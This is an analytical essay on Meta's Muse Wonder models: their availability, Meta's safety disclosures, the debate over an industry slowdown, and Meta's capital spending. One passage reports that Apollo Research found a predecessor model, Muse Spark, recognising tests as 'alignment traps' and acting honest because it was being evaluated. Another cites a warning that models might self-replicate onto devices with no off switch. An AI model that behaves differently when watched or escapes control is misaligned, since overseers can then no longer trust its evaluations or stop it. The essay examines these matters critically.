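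Meta also measured how well the models handle tasks it hadn't focused on in the later stages of training. Muse Wonder Full did better on them than Muse Spark 1.3's results would predict, which Meta attributes to a larger and stronger base model. That is good for a personal agent, because nobody can list in advance everything its owner will ask for. It also makes safety testing harder, because a model with many abilities it wasn't trained for probably has some dangerous ones that nobody thought to test.

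For now, these models are mostly available to people who pay. Developers can use Muse Wonder for $4 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while Muse Wonder Full is only for subscribers to Muse Code, Meta's coding product. Meta said that Muse Wonder would come to the Muse assistant soon, starting with subscribers, and that it would later use the model to develop specialized ones for everybody. Charging for an expensive model is normal, but it leaves free users behind paying ones, which is a problem for Zuckerberg's argument that shared AI keeps people safe.

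### What Meta published about their safety

Meta tests its models under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers three kinds of catastrophic risk: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. It summarized the results for Muse Wonder in a model card, a document describing a model and its tests. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta could not rule out that the models would reach its high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse without safeguards. With safeguards, Meta judged the remaining risk moderate or lower in all three areas.

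Meta deserves credit for admitting this, and it makes the safeguards very important. Meta trained the models to refuse harmful requests, but people who download a model's weights can often train the refusals away. Chen describes both models as proprietary, and on the day of the release, Constantin (2026) noted in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta hadn't said whether it would publish the weights. If Meta published them, it could no longer count on the safeguards that reduced the risk. Otherwise, it will keep its best models under its own control, as Zuckerberg allowed for in August, though customers can still use them.

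The company also called Muse Wonder its "most aligned model to date". It released the model before publishing the full report, which it promised "soon" with more safety evaluations. When Meta introduced its Safety & Preparedness Reports in April, it said it would use them to explain its decisions to release models and to disclose "where our evaluations fell short". Such a report is most useful before a release, when critics can still change the decision.

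"Most aligned to date" is also a comparison with Meta's own earlier models, including Muse Spark. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, examined a version of Muse Spark shortly before its launch in April. Meta disclosed in *Introducing Muse Spark* that Apollo found the highest rate of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, that it had ever observed. Muse Spark often identified scenarios as "alignment traps" and reasoned that it should be honest because it was being evaluated. Such a model could get excellent safety scores without being any safer in ordinary use. A better score for its successor would therefore mean little unless Meta also showed that the successor was less aware of being tested.

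The Apollo test is a good example of the independent evaluation that Zuckerberg supported in his September post, because outsiders found something unflattering and Meta published it. The Muse Wonder risk ratings that Pogorelec describes are Meta's own judgments, and Artificial Analysis and Vals mainly measured the models' capabilities. Vals' result adds to the need for outside safety tests, because a model that is very good at finding security flaws is useful to attackers as well as defenders.

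OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 is an example of what Meta's full report could include. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which an outside group, Sequitur Research, measured how much simulated laboratory work the model could do on its own. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms that stood in for dangerous ones, then design a way to check its results. Readers learn much more from a test like this than from the word "moderate".

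Zuckerberg's safety plan relies on each lab noticing its own problems in time, but he gave a reason to involve outsiders. In an interview on September 25, he called the period after Llama 4, Meta's disappointing 2025 model, the "scariest moment", according to 龙's *扎克伯格谈Muse*. He had thought the company was on track, and it wasn't. Llama 4 fell short in capability, which is much easier to measure than alignment, yet the failure surprised him.

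It also relies on users, since he wrote in August that billions of people would scrutinize their agents. On *Cheeky Pint*, a podcast hosted by John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, he gave an example of how little they may see. Zuckerberg uses Muse as a martial arts coach that watches him through cameras in his gym and gives advice during the one-minute breaks between rounds. To do this, Muse writes its own video-processing software, which Zuckerberg never looks at, and he expects that everyone will soon be "writing tons of code" without knowing it. He can easily tell whether the advice is good and arrives on time, but not whether the code does anything else.

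### Whether one refusal defeats a slowdown

Forlini argued that Meta's refusal alone might ruin the plan to slow frontier AI development. She wrote that a slowdown is "only as effective as its weakest link", so if every company except Meta agreed to one, there could effectively be no slowdown. She also quoted an X user who thought that if one company defected, the others would have to speed up or be overtaken.

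The weakest-link comparison fits flooding better than it fits AI. A dike is only as good as its lowest point, because water can get in there however high the rest is. A single careless lab could cause a catastrophe, but the chance that some lab does so still depends on how careful the others are.

Suppose four labs each have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year if they race, and a 1 percent chance if they slow down. These numbers are invented, and the example treats the labs' risks as independent.

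| | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All four race | 7.8% |
| Three slow down, one races | 4.9% |
| All four slow down | 3.9% |

If three of the four labs slow down, they get about three-quarters of the benefit. The fourth lab might become more dangerous as it takes the lead, but its risk would have to rise from 2 percent to almost 5 percent to cancel that benefit.

The X user's objection is harder to answer, because it concerns whether the other three would stick to a slowdown, which depends on how close the holdout is to them. A company a year behind can race for months before its rivals lose many customers, but one that is two points behind the leader on a popular index can take their customers almost immediately. Muse Wonder therefore makes a voluntary slowdown less stable than it would have been in the summer, even though Zuckerberg's position hasn't changed.

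But this is an argument against relying on companies to volunteer, and Amodei wasn't relying only on that. A law requiring testing and embedded evaluators at every frontier company would apply to Meta whether or not Zuckerberg liked it. Some steps also don't need Meta's cooperation. For example, Anthropic can let evaluators into its offices without losing much to a company that keeps them out.

### Whether the other companies slowed

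There is little sign that they did. OpenAI responded to Muse with a rival product, Dots, before the end of September, and had published the system card for GPT-6.2 by November 21. Forlini reported that on the day Meta released Muse Wonder, Anthropic warned that AI models might be able to replicate themselves "within months". Anthropic thought this was most likely to happen on internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and televisions, which have no central off switch. It evidently thought the danger was getting closer, but in early December Amodei was still asking for legislation to pace frontier AI development.

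New releases don't prove that no lab slowed down. Models take months to develop, so a company that slowed down in September with a model nearly finished could still release it in November. Amodei had also said that progress would still seem fast under his plan. To find out whether the labs slowed down, outsiders would need to know how long each lab now tests a model before release and how much computing power it uses to develop the next one. The antitrust plaintiffs who accuse the companies of slowing down have the same difficulty.

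### The money behind the optimism

Meanwhile, Zuckerberg was spending so fast that it would be expensive for Meta to slow down. *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work* (Dina, 2026) is the source of most of these figures.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Reality Labs losses since 2021 | More than $85 billion |
| Capital spending in 2025 | $72 billion |
| Planned capital spending in 2026 | $130 billion to $145 billion |
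| Zuckerberg's figure for the AI commitment | $100 billion to $200 billion |
| Free cash flow, second quarter of 2025 | $8.55 billion |
| Free cash flow, second quarter of 2026 | $784 million |
| Off-balance-sheet debt, according to a Nikkei study | About $420 billion |

Meta's free cash flow, the money left after paying for operations and investments, fell by 91 percent in a year even though revenue rose by 28 percent. Spending on data centers is not directly comparable to Reality Labs' losses, because Meta can still use or rent out the data centers it builds but can't recover the losses.

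On the podcast, Zuckerberg recalled that at the end of 2025 Meta was about to write a check for "like $100 billion, $200 billion" although "we haven't seen the models yet". He asked Wang whether he was sure it would work. Wang answered that it wasn't clear at all, according to a Bloomberg report that Dina cites. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, kept warning that failure would be enormously costly, and Zuckerberg told Wang that Li had scared him a little. The claim in Dina's headline that Meta "spent" $200 billion is too strong, since Zuckerberg was describing a commitment and gave a very loose range. Meta hasn't disclosed a total that investors could compare with that range.

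Zuckerberg had explained such bets a year earlier, when Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the bigger risk. He said Meta would be "out of position" on the most important technology in history if superintelligence was possible in three years and the company had built for a five-year timeline.

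This is sensible reasoning for a company with Meta's profits, and so far the bet looks better than it did in July, when Zuckerberg told staff that agents hadn't progressed as quickly as expected. But the same reasoning applies to safety. If dangerous capabilities could arrive in three years and researchers are preparing for five, they won't be ready either. Amodei makes a similar argument for slowing down. Zuckerberg opposes a coordinated slowdown meant to protect everyone else, even though he is protecting Meta in case superintelligence arrives early.

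The spending also affects his promise that a lab will take whatever time it needs. If $145 billion of buildings and equipment lasted five years on average, it would lose about $2.4 billion in value every month, whether or not Meta had a new model to run on it. Meta could use the chips for older models or advertising, so a month's delay would cost less than that, but an executive deciding whether to hold back a finished model would still know that waiting costs money.

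### How Meta divides its computing power

None of these figures shows whether Meta is keeping Zuckerberg's September commitment to use the significant majority of its computing power to serve people. Capital spending pays for data centers, which Meta can use either to answer users' questions or to train its next model.

In a September 25 interview, Zuckerberg said that Meta was building a five-gigawatt training cluster, about five times the size of the Prometheus data center where it trained Muse Wonder, and that enough computing power could produce human-level general AI by brute force. If Meta used all five gigawatts for training, it would need more than five additional gigawatts for serving people in order to devote most of its computing power to them.

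Zuckerberg could reply that training a better Muse serves people, and that he promised only to limit the race toward recursive self-improvement. That would make the promise much easier to keep. Meta trained Muse Wonder to code better, and a model that writes better software can help customers build apps and help Meta's researchers build its successor. Meta would have to say whether such training counts as serving people or as self-improvement before anyone could check the split.
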